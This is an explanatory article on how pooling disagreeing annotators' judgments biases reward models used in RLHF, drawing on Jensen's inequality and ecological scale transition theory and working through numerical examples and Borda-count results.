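# Aggregation bias in reward models trained on averaged or pooled human judgments

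## How reward models learn from pooled human judgments

A reward model is a machine-learning model trained on human judgments to give a response or a behaviour a numerical score that reflects how much people prefer it. Chatbot developers train one late in the process, when the language model already writes fluent text but its answers still need to be made helpful, harmless and readable. Nobody has a formula for those qualities, but most people can read two answers and pick the better one. Annotators make these comparisons for the training data. They often disagree, and developers usually pool their judgments before training the reward model on them.

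This pooling can cause aggregation bias, in which the learned reward differs from what individual annotators prefer or from the value of individual moments in a conversation.

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks into four steps. Annotators first rank possible outputs of a language model. Where several annotators ranked the same output, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority. The developer then fits a reward model to the resulting rankings. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring outputs. A mistake in combining the rankings carries through to the final language model and can grow along the way. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the final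 step strongly favours high reward, even a small difference in score between two responses can shift a large amount of probability from one to the other.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons or to ratings

Most reward models learn from comparisons. The standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(A) for the reward of response A to some prompt, and r(B) for the reward of response B. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the reward gap, and the probability that an annotator prefers A depends on nothing else:

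P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t))

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. As the gap grows, each further increase raises the probability by less, and much of the trouble with pooling comes from this flattening.

Developers fit the model by maximum likelihood, that is, they look for the rewards under which the recorded choices are most probable. In practice this means minimising the average, over all recorded comparisons, of

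loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the result of this formula, so only differences between scores are meaningful, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). If a share p of annotators chose A, and the model can set the gap between that pair's scores independently of other pairs, the loss is lowest when the gap is log(p/(1 − p)).

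For ratings, an annotator gives a single response a score s, say from 1 to 5. The developer then trains the model to minimise the squared error (r − s)², as in ordinary least squares, but with a language model in place of a straight line.

It is still unclear whether regression on ratings or a Bradley-Terry model fitted to preferences gives the better reward model. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected ratings and preferences for the same prompts and responses. On RewardBench, their best model trained on ratings scored 93.0, a plain Bradley-Terry model scored 91.5, and a Bradley-Terry model that started from the ratings model and gave more weight to strong preferences scored 93.7. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) repeated the comparison across many base models and found that regression did much better, although the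 comparison data left out pairs that annotators could not tell apart. RewardBench counts how often a model ranks one designated response above another, so a model can score well and still misrepresent people who disagree.

### Where the pooling happens

Dropping the annotator's identity is the form of pooling that is easiest to overlook. The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for the annotator. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The reward model's input is the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the character's description, the conversation so far and the response to be scored, with nothing to identify the annotator. If two annotators choose opposite responses, the training data contain two rows with the same input and contradictory labels, but the model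 can give each response only one score. Differences between annotators are also pooled, less visibly, when each pair has only one annotator, because different people judge different pairs and the model treats them all as one person. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call this the assumption of homogeneous feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that pooling comparisons in this way does not recover a neutral "human preference", because the result depends on who and what the developer sampled, the assumed model of choice and the loss. It adds that methods without a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimization, have the same problem.

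Other developers combine the judgments before fitting the reward model. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025), the major public preference datasets either have one annotator per example or reduce several annotators' judgments to one consensus label. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA gathered over 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. The team kept the three closest scores and discarded the pair if those spanned more than two points. They then averaged the three scores, rounded to the nearest whole number, and excluded pairs that rounded to 0 from reward-model training. Agreement in the finished dataset is very high, which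 the team attributes partly to the filtering.

Strength of preference is often lost as well. Lambert reports that Anthropic's early RLHF work used an eight-point scale, then reduced each answer to a binary label for training.

Judgments can be pooled over time as well as over people. A whole episode, such as a conversation, may receive only one score. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) observes that in therapy, education and companionship, annotators often judge only the session as a whole. Its recorded conversations average 159 turns, and the training signal for each is one participant's answer to a single survey question about how positive they felt. Some datasets combine both kinds of pooling. For the test set in *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple LLM Judges* (2025), five experts each gave an overall rating to 600 dialogues, and all five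 agreed on only 45% of them. The final label was the average of the experts' scores for single ratings and their majority vote for pairwise comparisons.

Users also supply judgments, usually without knowing it. Meta trained models to predict several user reactions and kept two of them for selecting training examples. One predicts whether the user will continue the conversation within ten minutes, and the other predicts whether the user will give a thumbs up. Each model turns the reactions of many users into one probability.

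It is hard to tell how far these cases represent the leading laboratories. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documentation of six model families from five companies. The companies mostly explain what they asked annotators to do, but say little about how they chose and trained those annotators or how they filtered the data afterwards. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them.

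### One response pair, from judgments to training rows

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. A user asks how to tell a friend that his business plan is weak. Response A is blunt and specific, while response B is gentle and vague. Five annotators rate A at 5, 4, 4, 2 and 2, and B at 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4. On the NVIDIA scale, where negative numbers favour A, they answer −2, −1, −1, +1 and +2, so three prefer A and two prefer B.

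| What the developer does | Training rows | Reward gap (A minus B) that fits this pair best |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps every comparison, drops the names | Five: A chosen in three, B chosen in two | log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 |
| Takes the majority label | One: A chosen | No limit |
| Averages the three closest scores and rounds | One: −1, A slightly better | No limit, if the loss uses only the direction |
| Averages all five scores and rounds | None: −0.2 becomes 0, a tie | Nothing to fit |
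| Averages the ratings | Two: A at 3.4, B at 3.2 | 0.2 rating points |

The entry is "no limit" because, with a single training row that has A as the winner, the loss −log σ(gap) keeps falling as the gap grows. In a real reward model, the other training pairs and a short training run do limit the gap, but for reasons unrelated to the two annotators who preferred B. The last row of the table is in rating points, while the gaps above it are on the Bradley-Terry scale, so 0.2 and 0.41 do not contradict each other.

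### One conversation, from judgments to training rows

Now take a conversation in which the assistant speaks five times. The user wants to dispute an electricity bill. The assistant asks which months the bill covers, explains the meter readings, gives a wrong deadline for complaints, corrects it when the user objects, and drafts a short letter. Suppose these turns are worth 2, 2, −3, 2 and 1 to the user, and that the user's score for the whole conversation is their sum, 4. (People may not add up moments in this way.)

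Lambert writes that developers normally collect a preference only on the last response in a conversation, and NVIDIA did so for HelpSteer3-Preference. The training row then compares two versions of the letter, with the first four turns as context. The score of 4 never arises because nobody judges the wrong deadline.

A developer who does have the score of 4 must divide it among the turns. An even split gives each of the five turns 0.8, so the wrong deadline gets the same reward as its correction. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* instead has a language model read the transcript and divide the score into parts that must sum to the total. The quality of the turn rewards then depends on how well the language model judges each turn. Even splitting also occurs outside reward modelling. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) uses outcome-only training as its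 baseline, where an automatic check, not a human rating, determines whether the agent succeeded at the task. That result sets the credit for every word the agent produced, so useful questions, errors and later repairs are all credited equally.

Annotators can also judge each reply during the conversation, as some of Meta's annotators did while chatting with the characters. This method yields five judgments for the electricity conversation but takes five times the effort.

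### What the learned reward is compared with

To call a learned reward distorted is to compare it with something, and there are three natural candidates.

One benchmark for the learned score is each individual's reward. If annotator i has reward function r_i, the error for that annotator is the gap between the single learned score and r_i. Wherever people's rewards differ, a single score must be wrong for at least one of them, however the developer pools the judgments.

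Another possible target is the mean of the individual rewards, which economists call utilitarian welfare. It is a single function, so a single reward model can in principle match it. Taking the mean assumes that one person's reward is comparable with another's, which is hard to establish from comparison data. Liu and colleagues describe models in which each annotator has a reliability factor β and prefers A to B with probability σ(β × gap), where the gap is the annotator's reward for A minus their reward for B. A careful annotator with a mild preference can therefore make the same choices as a careless annotator with a strong one.

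Each turn in a conversation also has its own reward, which is the turn's value given everything before it. A reward model can predict the scores of whole conversations well and still be wrong about most of the turns.

The right comparison depends on why the developer asked annotators. The InstructGPT team at OpenAI wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. Coyne calls this the extension model. Under it, annotators stand in for the designers, so disagreements like the 3-to-2 split over the business plan are noise, and a majority label is usually good enough. If annotators are instead there as evidence of what a community thinks, the split is what the developer needs to measure, and a majority label discards it. If they have some authority to decide on the public's behalf, the split is a vote, and the method of combining their judgments needs its own moral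 justification.

### Three kinds of harm

Pooling can lose information without introducing bias. Averaged ratings are the clearest example. For n ratings with average s̄, the sum of the squared errors (r − s_i)² equals n(r − s̄)² plus a term that does not depend on r. The best-fitting reward for response A is therefore 3.4 whether the developer trains on the five separate ratings or on five copies of their average. That reward is unbiased if the developer wants the mean rating, but the average doesn't show that two of the five people disliked the response.

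Bias arises when rewards are averaged after passing through a nonlinear function. Suppose half the annotators have a reward gap of 4 in favour of A and the other half a gap of 1 in favour of B. The first group chooses A 98% of the time and the second 27%, so the pooled share is about 63%. The Bradley-Terry fit converts this to a gap of 0.51, while the mean gap is 1.5. More data will not close the difference, because the sigmoid compresses the strong preferences before pooling averages them (an instance of Jensen's inequality).

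A quantity can also be unidentifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of the given kind would not determine it. If every annotator had a gap of 0.51, the pooled share would again be 63%, but the mean gap would be 0.51 instead of 1.5. Halpern and colleagues make the general point that, unless the function from gaps to probabilities is a straight line, two populations can produce the same pooled shares and differ in their mean reward. A developer who knew how widely the gaps were spread could correct the bias, but the spread cannot be worked out from the pooled share. Statisticians have long worked with similar data in ecological inference, the field that estimates individual behaviour from group totals. The score of 4 for the electricity conversation has the same problem. Turn rewards of 2, 2, −3, 2 and 1 fit it, as do five rewards of 0.8, and a thousand more overall scores for that conversation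 would not show which set is correct.

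## Why the average of a curved function differs from the function of the average

In the earlier example, pooling two groups of annotators gave a learned reward gap of 0.51, although the groups' mean gap was 1.5. The same kind of error arises whenever someone averages the outputs of a curved function and treats the result as the output for the average input. The mathematician Johan Jensen published the general rule in 1906, and ecologists have since developed practical ways to measure the error.

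### Jensen's inequality

For a linear function, whose graph is a straight line, the average of the function equals the function of the average. Denny (2017), in *The fallacy of the average*, gives the example of ocean plankton, whose cells absorb carbon dioxide in proportion to their diameter. Suppose half the cells are 10 micrometres across and absorb 400 units per second, while the other half are 20 micrometres across and absorb 800. The mean rate is 600 units per second, which is also the rate for a cell of the mean diameter, 15 micrometres.

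A convex function curves upwards, so a straight line between two points on its graph lies above the graph. Denny's example is a cold-blooded animal whose metabolic rate triples with every 10°C of warming. If its rate is 1 at 10°C, it is 3 at 20°C. An animal that spends half of each day at each temperature has a mean rate of 2, but at a constant 15°C its rate would be √3, or about 1.73.

A concave function curves downwards and has the opposite effect. A leaf loses heat roughly in proportion to the square root of the wind speed. In wind that alternates between 0 and 10 metres per second, the mean square root is 1.58, while a steady 5 metres per second gives 2.24. The leaf loses 29% less heat in the alternating wind, although the average wind speed is the same.

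Jensen's inequality extends these examples to any number of values, in any proportions:

mean of f(X) ≥ f(mean of X) if f is convex

mean of f(X) ≤ f(mean of X) if f is concave

For a smooth convex function f, a tangent line shows that the average of f(X) is at least f(mean of X). The curve lies on or above its tangent at the mean of X, so the average height of the curve is at least the average height of the tangent. Because the tangent is straight, its average height is its height at the mean, which is f(mean of X).

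The left side minus the right side is the Jensen gap. It is 0 for the plankton, +0.27 for the animal and −0.65 for the leaf.

A plant's uptake of carbon also follows a concave curve, because extra light helps a shaded leaf a lot and a brightly lit leaf very little. An estimate of uptake from average light is therefore too high. Ruel and Ayres (1999) point out in *Jensen's Inequality Predicts Effects of Environmental Variation* that the shape of the curve is enough to predict the direction of the error, but the size of the error also depends on how the input varies.

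### The second-order expansion

A short calculation gives the approximate size of the Jensen gap. Write m for the mean of X. Close to m, a smooth function resembles a parabola:

f(X) ≈ f(m) + f′(m)(X − m) + ½ f″(m)(X − m)²

Here f′(m) is the slope of the curve at the mean, and f″(m) is its second derivative, which is positive where the curve is convex and negative where it is concave. Now average both sides over all the values of X. The deviations X − m average to zero, so the slope term disappears. The squared deviations average to the variance, which leaves

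mean of f(X) ≈ f(m) + ½ f″(m) Var(X)

The last part, half the second derivative times the variance, is the transition term. For the animal that alternates between 10°C and 20°C, the variance is 25 and the transition term is 0.26, close to the true gap of 0.27. If f is a parabola, the formula is exact.

Curvature and variance are multiplied together, so a large value of one has no effect when the other is zero. Denny compares two imaginary species at an average temperature of 30°C. One performs well over a wide range of temperatures, and the other has a narrow, sharply curved peak. When the temperature alternates 3°C above and below the average, the first species loses 6% of its performance and the second loses 30%. A swing of 4°C raises the losses to 11% and 66%. Under the formula, the loss grows with the square of the swing, so it should increase by a factor of about 1.8. The first species'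 loss does, but the second's increases by a factor of 2.2, so a parabola no longer describes its curve well over that range.

### Two inputs that vary together

Many outcomes depend on two inputs at once. The simplest case is a product, for which the rule is exact:

mean of XY = (mean of X)(mean of Y) + Cov(X, Y)

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), is positive when high values of X tend to occur with high values of Y. Marine animals that release eggs and sperm into the sea depend on a positive covariance between the two concentrations. Suppose half the water holds 10 eggs and 10 sperm per litre and the other half holds none. The average concentrations are 5 and 5, so their product is 25, but the average of the product is 50. Fertilisation depends on the product, so a calculation from average concentrations gives half the true rate. The error can be much larger in real seawater. Denny describes experiments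 in which turbulence drew eggs and sperm into intertwined threads, and fertilisation was two or even three orders of magnitude higher than the estimate from averages.

For a general function of two inputs with means a and b, the expansion is

mean of f(X, Y) ≈ f(a, b) + ½ f_XX Var(X) + ½ f_YY Var(Y) + f_XY Cov(X, Y)

where f_XX and f_YY measure how the function curves in each input, and f_XY measures how much the effect of one input depends on the other. The terms multiply quickly. Wilson and Gerber (2021), in *Theoretical insights from upscaling Michaelis–Menten microbial dynamics in biogeochemical models*, studied the carbon dioxide that soil microbes release, which in their model depends on five varying quantities. Their expansion has five variances and ten covariances.

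### Scale transition theory

Ecologists often measure how a population grows in a small area and want to know how it will grow across a region. The ecologist Peter Chesson developed scale transition theory for this problem. Chesson defined the scale transition in *Spatial scales in the study of reef fishes* (1998) as the difference between population dynamics on a large scale and what one would predict from small-scale measurements.

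Scale transition theory starts from a local rule that gives a population's growth at one place from the conditions there, then averages that rule over places with different conditions. *Scale Transition Theory for Understanding Mechanisms in Metacommunities* (Chesson, Donahue and colleagues, 2003) splits this average into two parts. The "mean field" is the growth the rule would give if every place had average conditions. The rest is the scale transition, which comes from the rule's curvature combined with the variation between places.

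They illustrate it with the logistic equation, in which a patch with N individuals has N[1 + r(1 − N/K)] individuals a year later, where r is the growth rate and K is the number at which growth stops. Suppose r = 0.5, K = 100, and one patch has 20 individuals while another has 80. After a year they have 28 and 88, an average of 58. The local rule applied to the initial average of 50 gives 62.5. Because the logistic equation is a parabola, the transition term accounts for the whole difference, −(r/K) × Var(N) = −0.005 × 900 = −4.5.

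Now suppose that environmental conditions keep the individuals distributed so that one patch always has 1.6 times the average number and the other 0.4 times. Chesson and colleagues show that the region then also follows a logistic equation, but with K divided by 1 plus the variance of those two multiples. The variance is 0.36, so regional growth stops at an average of about 74 per patch, although neither patch has a K of 74.

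Variation within a region can also affect whether its populations fluctuate or settle. Parasitoids are insects whose young develop in other insects and kill them. In the standard model of parasitoids and their hosts, both populations fluctuate violently if the parasitoids are spread evenly. The share of hosts that escape is a convex function of parasitoid density, so more hosts survive when the same number of parasitoids is spread unevenly. Average survival also falls more gently as the parasitoids multiply. As an approximate rule, if hosts and parasitoids are distributed independently, both populations settle at a stable level once the standard deviation of parasitoid density exceeds its mean.

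Chesson and colleagues also distinguish the average growth per individual over places from the average over individuals. Crowded places contain more individuals, so they count for more in regional growth. The average over individuals equals the average over places plus the covariance between growth per individual and relative density. In the logistic model, this covariance produces the entire scale transition.

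### Measuring the scale transition in a stream

In *The scale transition*, Melbourne and Chesson (2006) turned the theory into a five-step field method and applied it to algae grazed by insect larvae on the stones of an Australian stream. In *Applying scale transition theory to metacommunities in the field*, Melbourne, Sears and colleagues (2005) describe an earlier analysis of the same system in more detail, showing what each step involves.

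1. Define a model of the local dynamics. At any spot, algae of density A grow at a rate g(A), and grazers of density G eat them at a rate f(A)G.
2. Use the theory to find which combinations of curvature and variation matter. For this model there are three: the curvature of algal growth times the variance of A, the curvature of grazing times the same variance, and the slope of grazing times the covariance of A and G.
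3. Measure the local curves. The researchers kept grazers off some rocks and recorded growth from different starting densities, then recorded how much grazers ate at different densities. A logistic curve fitted growth best, and an S-shaped curve fitted grazing best.
4. Measure the variation. The researchers sampled algae and grazers at several spatial scales, in a study area that covered 42 kilometres of stream.
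5. Combine the curves with the variation to calculate the scale transition.

The 2005 analysis found that algae across the stream would settle at a density about 41% below the level that the local rule predicts from average conditions. Most of the reduction came from the curvature of algal growth, and the curvature of grazing offset part of it. The negative covariance between algae and grazers was too small to matter. According to the abstract of *The Scale Transition*, the 2006 analysis also found that variation within the stream greatly reduces algal growth and equilibrium density.

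In their first analysis, Melbourne and colleagues counted differences between samples 2.4 centimetres across as real variation. They corrected this in the second analysis and explained in an erratum that their fitted model treated differences at this scale as error, so the smallest usable scale was that of a rock about 10 centimetres across. The correction changed the result only slightly, but it could matter much more with noisier measurements, because counting error as variation inflates the transition term.

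The 2005 chapter also covers a crab that lives under rocks on the Pacific coast of North America. The supply of crab larvae varies enormously from site to site, but its variance term was negligible because the number of young crabs that join the population is close to a linear function of larval supply. Adult crabs crowd together under some rocks, where they compete, and this uneven density was enough to cancel nearly all of the adult growth that average density would predict.

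### When the expansion fails

Chesson and colleagues recommend the expansion mainly for small variation, where it shows which way the average starts to move and how fast. The gusty wind in the leaf example varies far more than that. The transition term is −0.28, less than half the true gap of −0.65, because a parabola fitted at 5 metres per second misses the steep drop in heat loss near 0. The term still has the correct sign, since the square root is concave everywhere and Jensen's inequality holds for any amount of variation.

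Skewed variation causes errors that the variance cannot reveal. Return to the animal whose metabolic rate triples every 10°C, and compare three daily routines with the same mean temperature, 15°C, and the same variance, 25:

| Routine | True mean rate | Rate from the expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Half the day at 10°C, half at 20°C | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| Four fifths at 12.5°C, one fifth at 25°C | 2.09 | 1.99 |
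| Four fifths at 17.5°C, one fifth at 5°C | 1.94 | 1.99 |

A short hot spell raises the mean rate more than an equally short and extreme cold spell lowers it. The next term of the expansion would capture most of this difference, but it requires a measure of skewness as well as the variance.

When a function curves upwards in one range and downwards in another, Jensen's inequality no longer fixes the direction of the error. Denny's curve of performance against temperature is concave around its peak and convex near the coldest temperature the animal tolerates, so temperature swings lower average performance near the peak and raise it near the cold limit. At an inflection point, where a curve changes from convex to concave, the second derivative is zero, so the transition term is zero however much the input varies. The true error can still be large if the variation is skewed. The sigmoid in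 the Bradley-Terry model has an inflection point at a reward gap of zero. The S-shaped grazing curve in the stream has one too, and algal density varied so much that the expansion broke down for that curve, so Melbourne and colleagues calculated the grazing terms exactly.

Denny's method avoids the approximation by using a computer to draw hundreds or thousands of values from the input's distribution, put each through the function and average the results. For this, the researcher must know or assume the whole distribution, whereas the expansion needs only its mean and variance.

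### A proposed translation to reward models

No published work appears to apply scale transition theory to reward models, so the following translation is a proposal and not an established result.

| Ecology | Pooling over people | Pooling over time |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Annotator | Moment in an episode |
| Local density | The annotator's reward gap, or reward for a single response | The reward of that moment |
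| Growth function | The sigmoid for comparisons, or the way the annotator uses the rating scale | The way a person turns moments into a judgment |
| Variation between patches | Differences between annotators | Differences between moments |
| Regional growth | The share who choose A, or the averaged rating | The score for the episode |

Ecologists usually start from known local conditions and predict the regional average. Developers fitting a reward model work in the opposite direction, starting from the pooled judgments and inferring the reward behind them. Wilson and Gerber discuss the same reversal for soil, where researchers fit models to gas measurements taken over a whole area. The fitted parameters are probably biased if the model assumes uniform conditions.

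The expansion gives the approximate size of this reversed error. If a single input has to reproduce the pooled average, the fitted value is

fitted input ≈ mean input + ½ f″(m) Var(X) / f′(m)

which is the mean input plus the transition term divided by the slope. In the animal example, someone who knew only the mean metabolic rate of 2 would infer a constant temperature of 16.3°C, when the true mean was 15°C. The formula gives 16.4°C. A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons makes an inference of the same form, with the sigmoid as the curve and the reward gap as the unknown input. On a flat part of a curve the slope is small, so even a small error in the pooled average can become a large error in the fitted input.

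A difference like the one between averaging over places and averaging over individuals also arises here, because some annotators supply more labels than others. In the earlier example, one group chose A 98% of the time and the other 27%. If both groups supply the same number of labels, the pooled share is about 63%. If the first group supplies three quarters of the labels, the share rises to 80%, although nobody's preferences have changed. The increase equals the covariance between how often each annotator chooses A and how many labels they contribute, divided by the average number of labels per annotator.

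The stream researchers' correction matters here too. An annotator who judges the same pair twice may give two different answers. The Bradley-Terry model already allows for this because it predicts the probability of choosing A. A developer who also counted these inconsistencies as differences between annotators would overestimate the variance and overcorrect.

Much of the theory's difficulty comes from population dynamics, which have no equivalent in reward learning. In ecology, growth and movement between patches change the densities, so the variance in one year depends on what happened the year before. Chesson and colleagues note that tracking those changes can be very complex. Fitting a reward model doesn't change the annotators' reward gaps, and nothing moves between annotators, so the developer needs the variance only once for a fixed set of judgments. A later round of data collection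 may have a different variance because annotators are judging new responses, but the developer can measure it again.

The order of moments can still matter within an episode. Denny warns that an animal's past temperatures may alter its present performance. If they do, a curve measured at constant temperatures gives the wrong average. People may likewise judge a moment in a conversation in light of what came before it, so applying one curve to each moment separately may not describe their judgment.

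Ecologists in the stream study could measure the algae on a rock directly, but a developer has to estimate an annotator's reward gap from choices, which requires several judgments from the same person. Chesson and colleagues add that the varying quantity should have a meaningful average, as density does. For rewards, that holds only if one person's reward is comparable with another's.

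## Pooled comparisons from people who disagree

A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to pooled comparisons usually learns a reward gap that differs from the annotators' mean gap. Suppose annotator i has a gap of g_i between responses A and B, and so chooses A with probability σ(g_i). With enough annotators, the share who choose A approaches the mean of these probabilities. The model has a single gap g for the pair, and it fits the data best when

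σ(g) = mean of σ(g_i)

The sigmoid is concave for positive gaps and convex for negative ones. By Jensen's inequality, if all annotators prefer the same response but to different degrees, the learned gap is closer to zero than their average gap. If they prefer different responses, the learned gap can be above or below the average.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, find the same error in direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO's derivation holds for a mixed population only if the mean of the sigmoids is close to the sigmoid of the mean.

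### Three worked cases

In each case below, all the annotators supply the same number of comparisons.

| Annotators' gaps (A minus B) | Mean gap | Sigmoid of the mean gap | Pooled share choosing A | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.806 | 1.42 |
| 4 and −1 | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.625 | 0.51 |
| 6, −1.5 and −1.5 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.454 | −0.18 |

With gaps of 2 and 1, the annotators differ only in how strongly they prefer A, and pooling causes little error. The second-order term approximates that error well. The sigmoid's second derivative, σ(m)(1 − σ(m))(1 − 2σ(m)), is −0.095 at the mean gap of 1.5. Half of that times the variance of 0.25 is −0.012, so the expansion gives a pooled share of 0.8057, compared with the true share of 0.8059.

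The earlier example, with gaps of 4 and −1, has the same mean but 25 times the variance. The transition term is now −0.296, and the expansion gives a share of 0.522 when the true share is 0.625. The expansion is too low because it approximates the sigmoid with a parabola, which keeps bending downwards while the sigmoid levels off as it approaches 1. A developer who relied on the expansion would expect a learned gap of 0.09, but the actual gap would be 0.51.

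Pooling reverses the preference in the last case. One annotator strongly prefers A and two mildly prefer B. The mean gap favours A by 1, but the learned gap favours B by 0.18. The strong annotator already chooses A 99.8% of the time, so increasing that annotator's gap to 60 would raise the pooled share for A by less than 0.001. The expansion is useless here, since it gives a share of 0.16.

Shirali and colleagues derive the same second-order expansion for pooled comparisons and use it to correct the training loss. The transition term has therefore already been published for this setting, although they do not connect it with ecology.

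### When the gaps follow a bell curve

Medical statisticians know this problem from trials that record a yes-or-no outcome for the same patients several times. A logistic model can include a constant for each patient or describe the population with a single curve. *Analyzing Incomplete Discrete Longitudinal Clinical Trial Data* states that if the patients' constants are normally distributed with variance V, effects in the individual model are larger than those in the population model by a factor of about √(1 + 0.346V).

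Annotators' gaps have the same structure, with each gap equal to the mean gap m plus a personal deviation. For normally distributed gaps, a common version of the formula is

learned gap ≈ m / √(1 + πV/8)

*GPCA* (2020), a paper on attention in neural networks, derives the formula by replacing the sigmoid with a cumulative normal curve. According to *Low Complexity Approximate Bayesian Logistic Regression for Sparse Online Learning* (2021), the sigmoid never differs by more than 0.02 from the cumulative curve of a normal distribution with variance 8/π. Each annotator then chooses as if normal noise with variance 8/π were added to their gap. Pooling over annotators adds the variance of their gaps, V, for a total of 8/π + V. Converting this wider normal curve back into a sigmoid gives the formula.

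A variance of 1 leaves about 85% of the mean gap, a variance of 4 leaves 62% and a variance of 25 leaves 30%. The constant depends on how one matches the two curves. Daunizeau (2017), in *Semi-analytical approximations to statistical moments of sigmoid and softmax mappings*, fitted it to simulations and obtained 0.368 instead of π/8 (about 0.393). With that value, the relative error in the pooled share stayed below 2% for means from −10 to 10 and variances from 1/16 to 256. The second-order expansion did much worse at high variance. For a mean gap of 1.5, it gives a negative probability once the variance exceeds about 17.

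The formula depends heavily on the bell shape. For a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 6.25, it gives a learned gap of 0.81. The two groups with gaps of 4 and −1 have the same mean and variance, but their learned gap is 0.51. The formula also can never produce a reversal, because it only divides the mean gap by a positive number.

*Marginally interpretable spatial logistic regression with bridge processes* (2024) describes the bridge distribution, a bell-shaped distribution that Wang and Louis introduced in 2003. If individual deviations follow it, the population curve is still exactly a sigmoid, but with every effect shrunk by a constant factor φ between 0 and 1. Pooled comparisons would then fit a Bradley-Terry model perfectly, provided φ were the same for every pair.

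Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) offer an interpretation in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* in which pooling does no harm. They assume that each response has one true value, and that each annotator adds a personal bias to it and then always chooses the response that looks better. If the differences in bias follow a logistic distribution, the share of annotators who choose response A over B is exactly the sigmoid of A's true value minus B's. The sigmoid then describes disagreement between people, whereas in the worked cases it describes each person's inconsistency. The assumption also requires the same spread of bias for every pair, which is hard to believe, since people surely agree more about whether a sum is correct than about whether a joke is funny.

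Uniform shrinkage would matter little in practice. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, and shrinking every gap by the same factor preserves the order. If shrinkage halves every reward in reinforcement learning, the developer can compensate by doubling the weight that training gives to reward. But gaps shrink more on prompts that divide people, and no single weight can correct for uneven shrinkage. Training will therefore change the language model's behaviour less on those prompts than the mean rewards would justify. *On marginal and conditional parameters in logistic regression models* (2018) makes a similar point about statistical effects, which can be constant within groups but vary once an analyst combines the groups.

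### When disagreement reorders the options

Disagreement that is symmetric around the mean shrinks a single gap but cannot reverse it. Suppose the mean gap m is positive and every annotator with a gap of m + d has a counterpart with a gap of m − d. The counterpart chooses A with probability σ(m − d) = 1 − σ(d − m). Since m + d > d − m, the two annotators' probabilities of choosing A add up to more than 1, so the pooled share choosing A is above one half and the learned gap has the right sign. The learned gap is also smaller than m, because the sigmoid is steeper below m than at the same distance above it, so the counterpart's probability falls below σ(m) by more than the first annotator's rises above it.

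A reversal needs lopsided disagreement, such as one annotator with a gap of 6 and two with gaps of −1.5. But with three or more options, symmetric disagreement can also produce a wrong order if people disagree more about some options than others. For example, half the annotators might give response A a reward of 6 and half might give it −2, while everyone gives B 1.5 and C 0.

| Response | Mean reward | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Average share | Learned reward (C set to 0) |
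|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | – | 0.509 | 0.558 | 0.534 | 0.63 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.491 | – | 0.818 | 0.654 | 0.97 |
| C | 0 | 0.442 | 0.182 | – | 0.312 | 0 |

A has the highest mean reward and wins a majority against both B and C. Each pair on its own is in the right order, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all three pairs ranks B first.

No set of scores can fit these shares exactly. The comparison of A with B implies a gap of 0.04, and that of B with C a gap of 1.5, so A should be ahead of C by 1.54, but the comparison of A with C implies a gap of only 0.23. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies such inconsistencies, including cycles in which two thirds of annotators prefer the first response to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. It divides a reward model's excess loss into a part from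 responses that the model cannot tell apart and a part from comparisons that no single reward can fit. A more detailed internal representation reduces the first part but can enlarge the second, because the model now distinguishes responses whose comparisons conflict. In the paper's experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, so using a larger reward model does not solve the problem of pooling.

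### The Borda count

The average share in the table is each response's Borda count, its average probability of being preferred to the options it is compared with. The name comes from a similar voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons always ranks options by their Borda counts. B comes first in the example because its average share is 0.654 and A's is 0.534.

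Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. When the score of response A increases slightly, the loss changes in proportion to the difference between the model's average predicted win rate for A and A's actual win rate. At the lowest loss this difference must be zero, so the predicted win rate equals the actual one, which is A's Borda count. The predicted win rate for a response with score r is the average of σ(r − r(z)) over the responses z it is compared with. This average rises with r, so a higher Borda count always goes with a higher score. The researchers trace the central equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who worked on it before Bradley and Terry.

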